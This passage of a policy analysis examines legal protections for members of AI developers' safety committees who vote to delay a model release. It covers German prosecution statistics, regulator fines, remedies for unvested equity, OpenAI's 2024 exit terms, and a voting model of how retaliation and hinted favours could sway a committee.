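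Prosecutors drop most of the complaints they receive. The figures below come from government answers to the state parliaments of North Rhine-Westphalia (*Behinderung von Betriebsräten*, 2018), Baden-Württemberg (*Straftaten gegen Betriebsverfassungsorgane in Baden-Württemberg*, 2025) and Berlin (*Verfolgung von Union Busting in Berlin*, 2024).

| How the case ended | North Rhine-Westphalia, 2015–2017 | Baden-Württemberg, 2020–2024 | Berlin, 2019 to June 2024 |
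|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence, no identified suspect, or a legal obstacle such as a missing complaint | 31 | 33 | 14 |
| Dropped as minor | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Ended with a payment or mediation | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Still open, transferred, merged or untraceable | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Charge or conviction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 45 | 27 |

The single case in North Rhine-Westphalia had led to a charge but not yet a verdict. The one in Baden-Württemberg ended in a fine. Among smaller states, Bremen's prosecutors had opened one investigation since 2020, according to the Bremer Senat's *Straftaten gegen Betriebsverfassungsorgane* (2024), and the Thüringer Landtag's *Union Busting in Thüringen* reports that courts there neither tried nor convicted anyone between 2014 and 2024.

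Lack of evidence was the main obstacle in Baden-Württemberg. Prosecutors found no grounds to open an investigation in 11 of the 45 cases and too little evidence to charge anyone in another 14. The figures do not show how many of these cases failed because nobody could prove intent, but intent is obviously difficult to prove. An employer who sincerely relied on a defensible reading of a complicated labour law has not committed the offence deliberately, even if a labour court later rejects that reading.

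Between 2007 and 2019, German courts reached final decisions on 76 people accused of crimes under the Works Constitution Act and convicted 15 of them, according to *100 Jahre betriebliche Mitbestimmung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020). All 15 received fines of at most 180 daily units, or about six months' net income. Some of them may not have been employers or managers, because the figures also include works councillors who betrayed company secrets. But the figures record only the most serious offence in each case, so they omit anyone convicted of a more serious crime at the same time.

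The threat of criminal penalties is weak. If someone files a complaint in 6.2% of cases of obstruction, and one complaint in 45 leads to a conviction, as in Baden-Württemberg, then about one case in 700 ends in a conviction. With a fine of 180 days' income, the expected penalty is roughly a quarter of a day's income. The two rates come from different groups of cases, and union officials may have called some lawful conduct obstruction, so the true figure could easily be several times higher, though still tiny.

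### Would different procedures help?

German reformers want prosecutors to be able to act without a complaint. Lower Saxony and Bremen proposed this in the Bundesrat in spring 2026. The labour and interior committees supported the motion, but the legal committee opposed it. The chamber then took it off the agenda for 12 June, according to the Hessische Staatskanzlei's *Abstimmungsverhalten Hessens in der 1066. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2026). A motion in the Bundestag made the same proposal.

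The change would help employees who have nobody to complain for them and let victims go to the police directly. It would help less with cases that prosecutors already receive. In Baden-Württemberg, legal obstacles of any kind ended only eight of the 45 cases, while more than half failed for lack of evidence.

Specialist prosecutors have not solved the problem either. Berlin assigns all these cases to one unit with specially trained staff, but the unit receives so few that it also works on other economic crime (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Bericht zur spezialisierten Zuweisung bei der Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin*, 2023). The unit charged nobody in these cases in the five and a half years covered by the table. North Rhine-Westphalia rejected a central office, partly because investigators need witnesses who live locally (MAGS NRW, *Schwerpunktstaatsanwaltschaft für Straftaten gegen Betriebsverfassungsorgane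 und ihre Mitglieder*, 2023). This objection would matter less for AI developers, most of which are headquartered in a few cities, but an office that handled only retaliation against safety committee members would receive almost no cases.

Employers oppose easier prosecution. Südwesttextil, a textile employers' association, argues that a vague suspicion or an outsider's accusation could start an investigation and damage a company's reputation. It also fears that employees would threaten to accuse an employer of "union busting" to get a better settlement when they leave. An AI researcher with millions of dollars in unvested equity would have a motive to make such a threat. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring an independent body to review the evidence before referring a case to prosecutors.

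Südwesttextil's objection is also some evidence that criminal law can deter employers. If they fear an investigation even when it is unlikely to end in a conviction, the number of convictions understates the law's effect. The head of an AI developer might worry more about a police search of his office than about a fine.

Nobody has measured this deterrent effect well. Employers still obstruct many German elections, but they might obstruct more without Section 119. Austria would be a useful comparison because it also has works councils. After a dispute in Tyrol, the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB (2026) demanded that Austria make obstructing works council elections a crime, and argued that the threat of punishment alone could deter employers. If Austria adopts the offence, researchers could compare how often employers obstruct elections before and after.

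### The case for criminal law

The best argument for criminal penalties is that they apply to executives personally. When a company pays damages, its shareholders bear the cost, and the manager who ordered the dismissal may lose nothing. Gitau and colleagues argue that the risk of prison would influence executives in a way that damages paid by the company cannot. A chief executive willing to spend $3 million of the company's money to remove a difficult committee member might hesitate if he could go to prison for it.

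A conviction also expresses public condemnation. An AI developer can say it settled a case to avoid a distraction, but it would struggle to explain a criminal record that way. Directors, investors and government customers might refuse to work with a convicted executive. This stigma partly explains why even a short sentence can frighten people who have never been in trouble with the police.

Prosecutors can also obtain evidence that an employee can't. With a warrant, they can search offices and seize phones before anyone deletes messages. This matters most in countries such as Germany, where employees have few ways to make an employer hand over internal documents. In the United States, an employee who sues can demand many such documents, though usually months after the dismissal.

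Longer prison sentences would probably add little deterrence. A German petitioner asked for a higher maximum under Section 119, pointing out that ordinary coercion carries up to three years, but the Deutscher Bundestag (2021) did not grant the request. Courts had not imposed sentences near the existing one-year maximum. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, and prosecutors may be even less willing to charge a manager if the sentence seems excessive for a dismissal.

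### Why a prosecution may not help the member

A criminal court must be sure of guilt, and retaliation cases seldom allow that much certainty. In the test case, there is a 60% chance that the vote contributed to the dismissal. That is enough for the member to win under a contributing-factor rule, but a criminal court that followed its own standard would acquit. The same would be true of most dismissals in which the company has a plausible security concern, as OpenAI says it had in October 2026.

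The prosecutor must also identify a particular person who intended to retaliate. If the personnel manager who signed the dismissal letter knew nothing of the vote, he is innocent. A head of product who complained about the committee member can say that he only expressed an opinion. An offence that covers anyone who knowingly takes part would help, but the prosecutor would still have to prove what each person knew.

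Executives who fear prosecution also have good reason to say nothing, and in the United States they can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. A judge can postpone the committee member's own lawsuit until the criminal case is over, which could delay it by years even though it is much more likely to succeed than the prosecution.

A criminal fine normally goes to the state. French victims can join a prosecution and ask the criminal court for damages, but in most American cases a committee member would still have to sue separately for her lost pay and shares. The prosecutor would also control the criminal case, and could continue it when she wanted to accept an apology and her old job, or drop the charges when she wanted a trial.

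### Can a criminal court presume retaliation?

Making the accused executive prove that he had a lawful motive could help with the problem of proof, but in a criminal trial it conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Civil courts can shift the burden of proof more easily. European Union law on workplace discrimination, for example, shifts it to employers in civil claims but does not require this in criminal cases. Japan's new one-year presumption also helps employees in civil disputes, but prosecutors must still prove their case.

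The law can sometimes require a defendant to prove a point without violating the presumption of innocence. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a drug-smuggling case, the European Court of Human Rights held that a criminal law may presume some facts against the accused, within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. English judges applied this approach to workplace safety in *R v Davies* (2002), upholding a rule that made an employer prove he had done everything reasonably practicable to protect people from danger. They upheld it because the employer was in the best position to know what he had done, the law regulated a business he had chosen to run, and he faced a fine, not prison.

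A company likewise knows best why it dismissed someone, so European courts might accept a similar rule for retaliation if the only penalty were a fine. Australia reverses the burden of proof for retaliation against safety committee members, and the only penalty there is also a fine. But a court can convict an employer of poor safety precautions without finding that he meant harm, whereas convicting him of retaliation condemns his motive. That makes it harder to justify convicting him because he could not prove an innocent motive, and much harder if he could go to prison.

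American constitutional law is stricter, because the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume the accused's intent. If retaliatory motive is an element of the offence, Congress therefore cannot make an executive disprove it. Congress could probably let him prove, as a separate defence, that he would have dismissed the committee member anyway, but the prosecutor would first have to prove that he acted because of the member's vote.

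In France, it is a crime to dismiss an employee representative without the labour inspector's permission, so prosecutors do not have to prove the employer's motive. They need only prove that the employee was protected, that the employer knowingly dismissed her and that it had no permission. Lawmakers could create the same offence for AI developers' safety committees if they required prior approval to dismiss a member. They could also make it a crime to destroy the committee's records or to defy an order to keep a member employed. These offences would not cover a smaller bonus or a dull assignment, but they would apply to executives who tried to evade the procedures that reveal retaliation.

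### Fines from a regulator

A regulator can usually impose or seek a fine without proving a crime, so it needs less evidence than a prosecutor. Its staff may also know the industry and see several complaints about the same company.

Regulators have used this power against retaliation, though not often. In 2014 the hedge fund adviser Paradigm Capital Management paid $2.2 million to settle the first retaliation case brought by the SEC, the US securities regulator. The firm had taken away its head trader's position and assigned him other work after he reported improper trades, and the case also covered the trades themselves. In 2016 the gambling-machine company International Game Technology paid $500,000 in the SEC's first case about retaliation alone.

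The Australian regulator ASIC won a larger penalty against TerraCom, a coal company. A former employee had alleged that people at the company were involved in falsifying coal quality test results. In 2020 TerraCom damaged his reputation with public statements about his allegations. ASIC sued in 2023, and in 2025 the Federal Court ordered the company to pay A$7.5 million, nearly US$5 million. This precedent would help a committee member whose employer publicly and falsely accused her of mishandling secrets, because TerraCom's statements were what harmed the whistleblower. But the penalty came five years after the statements, so a regulator is not necessarily faster than a prosecutor.

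Regulators can fine executives as well as companies. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. The bank also cut his bonus. Staley kept his job but lost a substantial amount of his own money, and the regulators did not have to prove a crime to a jury. A similar power would be useful against an AI executive who tried to find out how committee members had voted in a secret ballot. Congress also chose personal civil penalties over prison for supervisors when it protected Boeing's certifiers.

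The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, contains no criminal penalties or fines. Gitau and colleagues propose adding both. The Secretary of Labor could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation and an individual up to $10,000. An individual who knowingly and wilfully retaliated could go to prison for up to one year, or up to five if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger to the public or national security. Those liable would include anyone who authorised the retaliation or knowingly took part.

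The proposed fine for companies is large enough to matter. A developer with revenue of $5 billion could pay up to $50 million, almost 17 times what the member in the test case loses. Since the fine rises with revenue, a growing company could not easily treat it as a minor expense. The regulator would need to keep fines proportionate, because $50 million for one unfair performance review would be absurd.

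The proposed fine for individuals is much too small. $10,000 is trivial for an executive who earns several million dollars a year, and the company might reimburse him. The Secretary of Labor could therefore impose only a tiny fine on him or a huge one on the company, and any heavier penalty on him personally would require a criminal trial. A fine of up to a year's pay, which the company could not reimburse, would let the Secretary penalize him substantially without one.

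The five-year sentence would also apply more often than its label, an "aggravated offence", suggests. The proposal treats reports of public danger as exceptional, but safety committee members mainly make reports of this kind. Like the rest of the bill, the proposal would protect only disclosures, so an executive who dismissed a member solely for voting for more tests would face neither prison nor a fine.

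Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions. Like ÖGB in Austria, they hope the threat alone will change executives' behaviour. The German experience suggests that executives may eventually ignore such a threat. Regular, moderate fines from a regulator would probably deter them more, even if no executive feared prison.

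## What can a dismissed member recover, and how soon?

A member who wins a retaliation case can usually recover her lost pay and sometimes her job, but the judgment may come years after the release she opposed. She is much less certain to recover her unvested shares, which make up five sixths of the loss in the test case. California's SB 53 gives her the best chance of returning to work quickly. As with the rules on proof, applying these laws to the test case means assuming they cover her vote.

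### What each law offers

Reinstatement returns an employee to her job. Back pay is what she would have earned between her dismissal and the judgment, normally minus what she earned elsewhere. Compensatory damages cover other losses, such as distress or harm to her career.

| Law | Before the case is decided | If the employee wins | Unvested equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Court order if there is "reasonable cause" to believe the company retaliated | Legal fees; no other payment named | Not mentioned |
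| Federal bill | Probably reinstatement by the Labor Department | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages, legal fees | Not mentioned |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Reinstatement by the Labor Department | Reinstatement, back pay, other damages, legal fees | Not mentioned, but the remedy must make the employee "whole" |
| United Kingdom | Reinstatement or full pay if she has a "pretty good chance" of winning | Reinstatement or uncapped compensation | Can count as a loss |

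SB 53's section on retaliation, as FindLaw reproduces it, provides for injunctions and legal fees but does not mention back pay, reinstatement or damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, nevertheless says that covered employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer. That is probably right, because a right to sue would otherwise be of little use to someone who has already lost her job. But a company could point out that California's Labor Code expressly preserves damages for breaches of the general whistleblower law, and that this provision does not cover SB 53's chapter.

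SB 53's remedies add to those in other laws. The member could sue under the general law if she reported a violation. She could also claim wrongful dismissal contrary to public policy, which in California can bring damages for distress and, in bad cases, punitive damages. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for breaches of SB 53's safety rules, but the member would not receive that money.

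The House version of the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would entitle an employee who wins to reinstatement with her old seniority, twice her back pay with interest, and compensatory damages. It does not provide for punitive damages. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, argues in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that doubling the back pay serves a similar purpose and spares her the heavy burden of proving that she deserves punitive damages.

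An employee can sue under the bill only after complaining to the Labor Department and waiting 180 days. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from the law that protects airline employees, which allows only 90 days to complain. She should not rely on the firm's statement that she would have at least three years to file a claim, because the bill's long time limits apply to lawsuits.

Remedies vary under other laws. New York's Section 740 allows reinstatement or future pay instead, lost wages and, for malicious retaliation, punitive damages. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to provide interim relief and full compensation, but leaves the details to them. In France, a representative whose employer dismissed her without permission can demand her job back and pay for the time she was away.

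### Returning to work before the judgment

A safety committee can decide on a release in days, but a legal case can take years. Trevor Murray's case against UBS lasted more than thirteen years, and Freeths' *Employment Tribunal statistics* reports that British employment tribunals are already listing some hearings for 2030. In the test case, the company dismisses the member six weeks after she votes for delay, when the committee may be about to vote on the same model again. A temporary order might return her to the committee in time for that vote, which damages awarded in 2030 could not do.

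Under SB 53, a California judge must issue an appropriate order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. California had already adopted the "reasonable cause" standard for other retaliation claims in 2017. The law firm Goodwin (2017) warned employers at the time that they might have to reinstate an employee and work with them through many months of litigation.

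In the test case, the timing of the dismissal and the 60% chance that the vote contributed to it should be enough. But the company could dismiss her again for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". If it reinstated her and then fired her over the confidential file, she could argue that the file is plainly related to her claim, because the company's defence relies on it. She would find it harder to challenge a dismissal over a new accusation about something else.

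British interim relief is much harder to obtain. The Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026), guidance by the tribunals' presidents, explains that an employee must apply within seven days of dismissal, a deadline the tribunal cannot extend. A judge normally decides the application from documents and legal argument alone, after a video hearing of at most three hours. The employee needs a "pretty good chance" of winning at the final hearing, which the guidance describes as closer to certainty than to mere probability.

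The member in the test case would almost certainly fail. She would have to show that the vote was the main reason for her dismissal, and the confidential file gives the company a credible alternative explanation. According to the guidance, judges can usually resolve such a dispute only at the full hearing, and every extra legal hurdle makes success less likely. She would also have to argue that an AI developer's committee counts as a safety committee.

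A 2026 appeal ruling helps her a little. In *Existence of factual dispute not of itself determinative of interim relief application*, Meyer and Loxley (2026) report that a tribunal must still assess the evidence and cannot refuse interim relief merely because the two sides disagree about the facts. If she had a message in which the head of product asked for her removal because of her vote, the judge would have to weigh it.

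The tribunals say that most applications for interim relief fail, but not how many succeed. They once received perhaps 20 applications a year across Great Britain. Most offices now receive about that many every month, partly because claimants use AI to write them. The increase leaves judges less time for ordinary hearings, so claimants wait longer for the final decision that interim relief is meant to help them wait for.

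If an employee obtains interim relief and the company refuses to take her back, the tribunal orders it to keep paying her until the final hearing. She keeps this money even if she loses her case, according to BDBF's *Public interim relief applications*. She therefore has no reason to hurry, while the employer bears the cost of any delay, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Interim relief* points out. This puts strong pressure on a small company, but a large AI developer might gladly pay $0.5 million a year to keep a member off its safety committee.

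Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Labor Department makes the first decision. It is supposed to investigate within 60 days, though it often takes much longer. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, it orders the company to reinstate the employee, and the company's objections do not suspend the order.

Companies have sometimes defied such orders successfully. David Welch, the chief financial officer of a small Virginia bank, lost his job in 2002 after raising concerns about its accounts. An administrative judge ruled in his favour in 2004 and later ordered the bank to take him back. The bank refused, and in 2006 a federal court declined to enforce the order. In 2007 a review board decided that the law had not protected his complaints. In a different case, also in 2006, the Second Circuit overturned an injunction enforcing a preliminary reinstatement order, though its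 judges disagreed about why.

It is unclear whether the federal AI bill would allow preliminary reinstatement. Gitau and colleagues write that it provides relief only after an employee wins, and they want Congress to add injunctions like California's. The bill borrows the airline procedure, which includes preliminary reinstatement, but makes an exception for its own list of remedies, which go to a "prevailing" employee. A company could therefore argue that she must win first, though Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

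Even the fastest of these orders would not stop a release, because a reinstated member has only one vote. To keep a company from dismissing a member to change the result, lawmakers could bar a second vote on the same model until a judge has ruled on her request for a temporary order. The ban would need a short time limit, perhaps two weeks, so that a weak claim could not delay a product for months.

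### Does back pay include unvested equity?

At AI developers, an award based on salary alone can leave out most of what an employee has lost. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on those terms with a four-year grant would start with roughly $1.0 million to $1.3 million in unvested shares. If the company's value doubled soon afterwards, she could have almost as much at stake as the member in the test case. A senior researcher could hold far more. People who report their pay online may not be typical.

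None of the three American laws in the table mentions unvested equity, so courts would have to decide whether shares count as pay. Gitau and colleagues call the case law thin and contested. They cite *Shah v. Skillz* (2024), in which a California appeal court held that stock options are not "wages" under the state's Labor Code. The employee still recovered damages for breach of contract, so the ruling is less harmful to a committee member than it sounds.

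A member could claim her lost shares as compensatory damages even if a court refused to call them back pay. But back pay would be worth more to her under the federal bill, which doubles only back pay. In the test case, the doubling could add $2.5 million. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not double anything, but it entitles an employee to all relief needed to make her whole, so she has a good argument for recovering the shares once. British tribunals compensate for financial loss, which can include lost share awards, and they apply no cap if the employer dismissed her for a protected disclosure or for safety committee work.

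Even a court that treats equity as pay might not treat all of it as *back* pay. Suppose the member's shares would have vested evenly over four years and the court rules after one. Shares worth $625,000 would have vested by then. The other $1.875 million depends on whether she returns to work with her old vesting schedule, and the "seniority status" that the bill would restore may not include a share grant. If she does not return, the company can argue that she might have resigned before the remaining shares vested.

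The court must also value shares that may not trade on any market. If they were worth $2.5 million when the company dismissed the member and $5 million at judgment, an award based on the earlier value would cover only half of her loss. The simplest solution is to give her the shares themselves, on the dates they would have vested.

Gitau and colleagues propose adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the bill's definition of back pay. They also suggest letting a successful whistleblower's shares vest early, so that she doesn't have to depend for years on a company she has won a case against. But early vesting would also give her more than she lost, since she could leave immediately with shares that her colleagues must work another three years to earn.

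### OpenAI's 2024 exit terms

Until 2024, leaving OpenAI could put even vested shares at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April of that year, received exit papers that would have barred him from ever criticising the company. In a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said it was clear that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he refused to sign. The equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

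Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed over an alleged leak, was about to receive his first shares, worth close to $1 million. According to thezvi's summary of his account, OpenAI offered him the shares if he signed its exit papers, and he declined. Thezvi suspects that OpenAI timed the dismissal to gain this leverage. The timing alone does not prove it, because if a company makes all employees wait a year for their first shares to vest, anyone it dismisses in their first year will leave before then. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait before their shares begin to vest. This removes one opportunity for pressure, though most of a new employee's grant is still unvested.

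OpenAI's retreat was also less complete than a court order would have been. It promised not to enforce the ban on criticism, which, as thezvi points out, is different from revoking it. A later chief executive could decide to enforce it. Kokotajlo also owed his success to publicity, which a committee member might not be able to get if her dispute concerns a confidential meeting about an unreleased model.

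A former employee may find it hard to sell even the shares she keeps. Staff of a private company can often sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, and in 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI could exclude former employees from these sales. OpenAI then said it would treat current and former staff alike. A dismissed member who is excluded from a sale might be unable to use her shares to pay a lawyer, even if they are worth $2 million.

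### What is the member's claim worth?

Suppose the member in the test case is out of work for a year and has a 50% chance of winning. She has lost $3.0 million. If the court doubles her back pay but excludes her equity, she receives $1.0 million if she wins, so her expected recovery is $0.5 million, a sixth of her loss. The table compares this recovery with awards that include all of her equity at its value when the company dismissed her. The table leaves out legal costs, interest and damages for distress.

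| Award | If she wins | Expected value at 50% | Expected value at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double back pay, no equity | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |
| Pay and equity, neither doubled | $3.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.75 million |
| Double back pay, equity once | $3.5 million | $1.75 million | $0.88 million |
| Pay and equity, both doubled | $6.0 million | $3.0 million | $1.5 million |

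Only the last award has an expected value equal to her loss, because doubling everything exactly offsets a one-in-two chance of winning nothing.

A 50% chance may be optimistic. *Making whistleblowing work for society* (APPG for Whistleblowing, 2020), a report for a group of British parliamentarians, covers 603 whistleblowing cases that reached at least a preliminary hearing between 2015 and 2018. Only 12% of the claimants succeeded. *Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing*, by the barrister Joseph England (2023), estimates that about a quarter of the claims that go to trial succeed, but that about two thirds of all claims settle first. Because so many claims settle, a well-documented one probably has a better chance than either rate suggests. American rules of proof also differ from British ones.

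Her award could shrink further if she finds work quickly. If a rival hires her at the same salary after two months, her back pay falls to about $83,000, or $167,000 when doubled. She may still have lost most of her $2.5 million in shares, unless her new employer replaces them. The employees other companies most want to hire would therefore gain least from the federal bill's main remedy, unless it includes equity.

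Delay and legal costs further reduce the value of a dismissed member's claim. American lawyers who charge only if they win commonly take a third or more of the award. The federal bill would make the company pay reasonable legal fees and would add interest to back pay, but only if she won. Until then, she would have to live on her savings or a new salary.

A low award also weakens her bargaining position. A company that expects to lose $0.5 million on average has little reason to offer much more than that plus the cost of a trial. Gitau and colleagues argue that a $600,000 payout would not matter to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. Even the largest award in the table would be a thousandth of that annual spending.

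### Contracts and visas

The member may be unable to take her claim to court. Many American employers require staff to agree to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears the case and the loser has very limited rights of appeal. SB 53 does not forbid this. California tried to ban employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that federal law overrode the ban. A California judge can still issue a temporary order while arbitration is pending if the final award would otherwise come too late to help.

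Since 2010, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has barred mandatory arbitration of retaliation claims brought under it, and the federal AI bill would do the same. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warns that the bill would also override confidentiality agreements that interfere with an employee's rights.

An unenforceable agreement can still frighten someone who does not know it is unenforceable. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024 that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which represented some of the whistleblowers. The SEC already forbids companies to obstruct reports to it, even through agreements they never enforce. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to include the same rule. A law for safety committees should also let a member show the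 relevant test results to her lawyer, because otherwise she would have to break her contract to find out whether she had a claim.

If the company settles by paying the dismissed member for her silence, her former colleagues on the committee never learn whether the company admitted anything. They may assume the worst about the company or about her. The law could require the company to tell its independent directors about every such settlement and the member's original complaint.

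For a member from abroad, losing her job may also mean leaving the country. Many researchers at American AI developers hold H-1B visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. After losing a job, a visa holder normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The federal bill would allow her to go to court after 180 days, four months after that period ends. A temporary court order in California could restore her job in time, but only if she asked for it almost immediately.

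Gitau and colleagues propose giving sponsored employees permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. The protection would begin once the employee made a credible case, even if she had not yet won. They also want the law to treat withdrawing sponsorship as retaliation, which would prevent a company from ending her right to stay while keeping her formally employed.

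### Returning to the committee

Courts seldom order an employer to take a dismissed employee back. British tribunals order reinstatement or an equivalent job in fewer than one in a hundred successful unfair dismissal claims. American judges can award future pay instead if relations have broken down too badly for the employee to return. Because the employer may have caused the breakdown, judges should be reluctant to accept its managers' hostility as a reason to deny reinstatement.

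The problem is worse on a safety committee because its members have to trust one another with secrets. The member in the test case would return to colleagues who had heard that she leaked a file, and she might suspect some of them of helping to dismiss her. If they stopped speaking frankly in front of her, the committee could make worse decisions even though the law had restored her seat. The federal bill would not clearly entitle her to that seat anyway, since it provides for reinstatement but doesn't mention committees. Her term might also have ended during the case.

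She should therefore be able to choose whether to return to her seat. If she wants it back, the company should restore it for at least the time left in her term when it dismissed her. If she would rather return to research or leave, she should keep her pay and shares, and the independent directors should choose her successor. If the managers who dismissed her made that choice, they could pick someone more agreeable, and a company might think that well worth $3 million.

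## Would protected members vote differently?

Some members would vote differently, especially those who think a model may be dangerous but expect their colleagues to approve it. Without protection, they risk a great deal by voting for delay and are unlikely to change the result. A member who is confident that a model is safe or that it is dangerous would probably vote the same way with or without protection.

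Votes on AI developers' safety committees are confidential, and nobody seems to have published a study of them. The evidence comes from economic theory and from studies of company directors and other workers.

### A model of one vote

Suppose a member of the seven-person committee in the test case must vote to release a model or delay it. She votes for delay if

π[pH − (1 − p)D] > q(1 − r)L.

The left side is the good she expects her vote to do. She thinks the model is dangerous with probability p. H is the value she places on averting the harm, and D is the cost of a delay that turns out to be needless. She multiplies the result by π, the chance that her vote is pivotal, because a vote that isn't pivotal changes nothing. The right side is what she expects to lose. The company retaliates with probability q, and if it does, she loses L and expects to recover a share r of that loss.

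In the test case she loses $3 million, so L is 3 if we count in millions of dollars. The other numbers are only illustrations. Suppose averting the harm is worth as much to her as $20 million of her own money, a needless delay is as bad as losing $5 million, and the chance of retaliation is 20%. Rearranging the formula gives the probability of danger above which she votes for delay:

p = [D + q(1 − r)L/π] / (H + D).

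Without retaliation, this threshold is 5/25, or 20%. If she faces retaliation with no remedy and has a 25% chance of being pivotal, it rises to (5 + 0.6/0.25)/25, or 29.6%. If she expects to recover a sixth of her loss, as she might under an award that doubles her back pay but ignores her equity, the threshold is still 28%.

| Chance of retaliation and share recovered | Threshold if π = 25% | Threshold if π = 5% |
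|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | 20% | 20% |
| 20% chance, nothing recovered | 29.6% | 68% |
| 20% chance, one sixth recovered | 28% | 60% |
| 20% chance, half recovered | 24.8% | 44% |
| 10% chance, half recovered | 22.4% | 32% |

A member who votes for delay bears the whole risk of retaliation however the others vote, so the chance that her vote is pivotal matters a great deal. On a committee of seven, it is pivotal only if the other six split evenly. If each of them independently has a 37% chance of voting for delay, the probability of an even split is about 25%. If each has a one-in-six chance, it is about 5%.

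Protection would therefore change the most votes on a committee that leans heavily towards release, where a member who puts the danger at between 20% and 68% now doesn't vote for delay. Changing one vote would rarely change such a committee's decision, but protecting all seven members might. If protection made the other six more willing to vote for delay, and π rose from 5% to 25% as a result, the seventh member's threshold would fall from 68% to 29.6%, even if she were no safer from retaliation herself.

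The model assumes that the committee's decision is final, that a delay would prevent the harm, and that the company punishes only votes for delay. On a committee that only advises, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, π would be the chance that her objection changes the chief executive's mind, which could be well below 5%. The model also treats a 20% chance of losing $3 million as no worse than a certain loss of $0.6 million, but someone with a large mortgage, or a visa that depends on her job, would fear the gamble more. It leaves out what she could learn from her colleagues. If three of them vote for delay, the danger is probably greater than she thought.

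Some members would vote for delay almost regardless of the personal consequences. If a member valued averting the harm at $200 million and had a 5% chance of being pivotal, her threshold for voting for delay would be 2.4% without retaliation and only 8.3% with it. At least 87% of the thirty whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have acted at least partly for moral reasons, and fear of retaliation had weighed on more than 40% of them. But all thirty eventually spoke up, and their colleagues who kept quiet may have cared less or had more to lose.

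### How a company could sway a whole committee

Suppose all seven members privately put the danger at 40%. If they had nothing to fear, they would all vote for delay. But a member who expects the others to approve the release believes her own vote cannot change the result, so even a slight worry about annoying her managers is enough to make her approve it too. If all seven expect this of each other, the committee unanimously approves a release that every member opposes.

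*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed how an outsider could bring this about on purpose. In its example, a property developer wants to buy a green space from three neighbours, who decide by majority vote and would all hate to lose it. She offers each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss of the green space if his vote turns out to be decisive.

Each neighbour is then better off voting yes, whatever the others do. If the other two agree with each other, his vote changes nothing, and he gains a penny by voting yes. If they disagree, his yes vote decides the outcome, but the developer makes up his loss and he still gets the penny. All three therefore vote yes. Since no single vote was decisive, the developer owes no compensation and gets the land for three pennies. Agreeing beforehand to vote no wouldn't help the neighbours, because each would still gain by breaking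 the promise.

An AI developer would be foolish to put such an offer in writing, but an executive could hint that he will remember anyone who helps him in a close vote. For this to work as well as in the example, he must be able to see how each member voted, and they must believe him and care only about the committee's decision. Dal Bó calculated what happens when these conditions fail. In the model above, a member who puts the danger at 40% values a delay at $5 million, which gives the following costs for a committee of seven:

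- If the company can pay for a vote but cannot pay extra for a decisive one, it must compensate four members, at a cost of $20 million.
- If members would also feel guilty about approving a dangerous release, however the others voted, the company must pay all seven for their guilt. At $1 million each, that costs $7 million.
- If a release needs unanimous approval, every vote is decisive and the company must compensate all seven members, at a cost of $35 million.

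A unanimity rule is therefore the best defence against bribery, but it would also let one stubborn member block every release. Dal Bó considered a compromise in which members can vote to switch to unanimity before a difficult decision. The fewer votes the switch requires, the more an outsider must pay to prevent it.

A ban on favours, like the one that covers German works councillors, would make these offers illegal, though a hinted offer is hard to prove. In Dal Bó's theory, the outsider gets her way without paying any large bribes. A company can likewise get its way without punishing anyone if no member dares to vote for delay, so the absence of retaliation is less reassuring than it seems.

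### Protecting the seat, not the dissent

A law that protected members only if they voted for delay would create a different problem, by giving them a reason to delay some models they would rather release. Suppose the company does not retaliate but is cutting jobs, and a member has a 10% chance of being made redundant. If voting for delay made it too risky for the company to dismiss her, that vote would be worth 10% of $3 million to her, or $0.3 million. With a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote, her threshold for voting to delay would fall from 20% to 15.2%.

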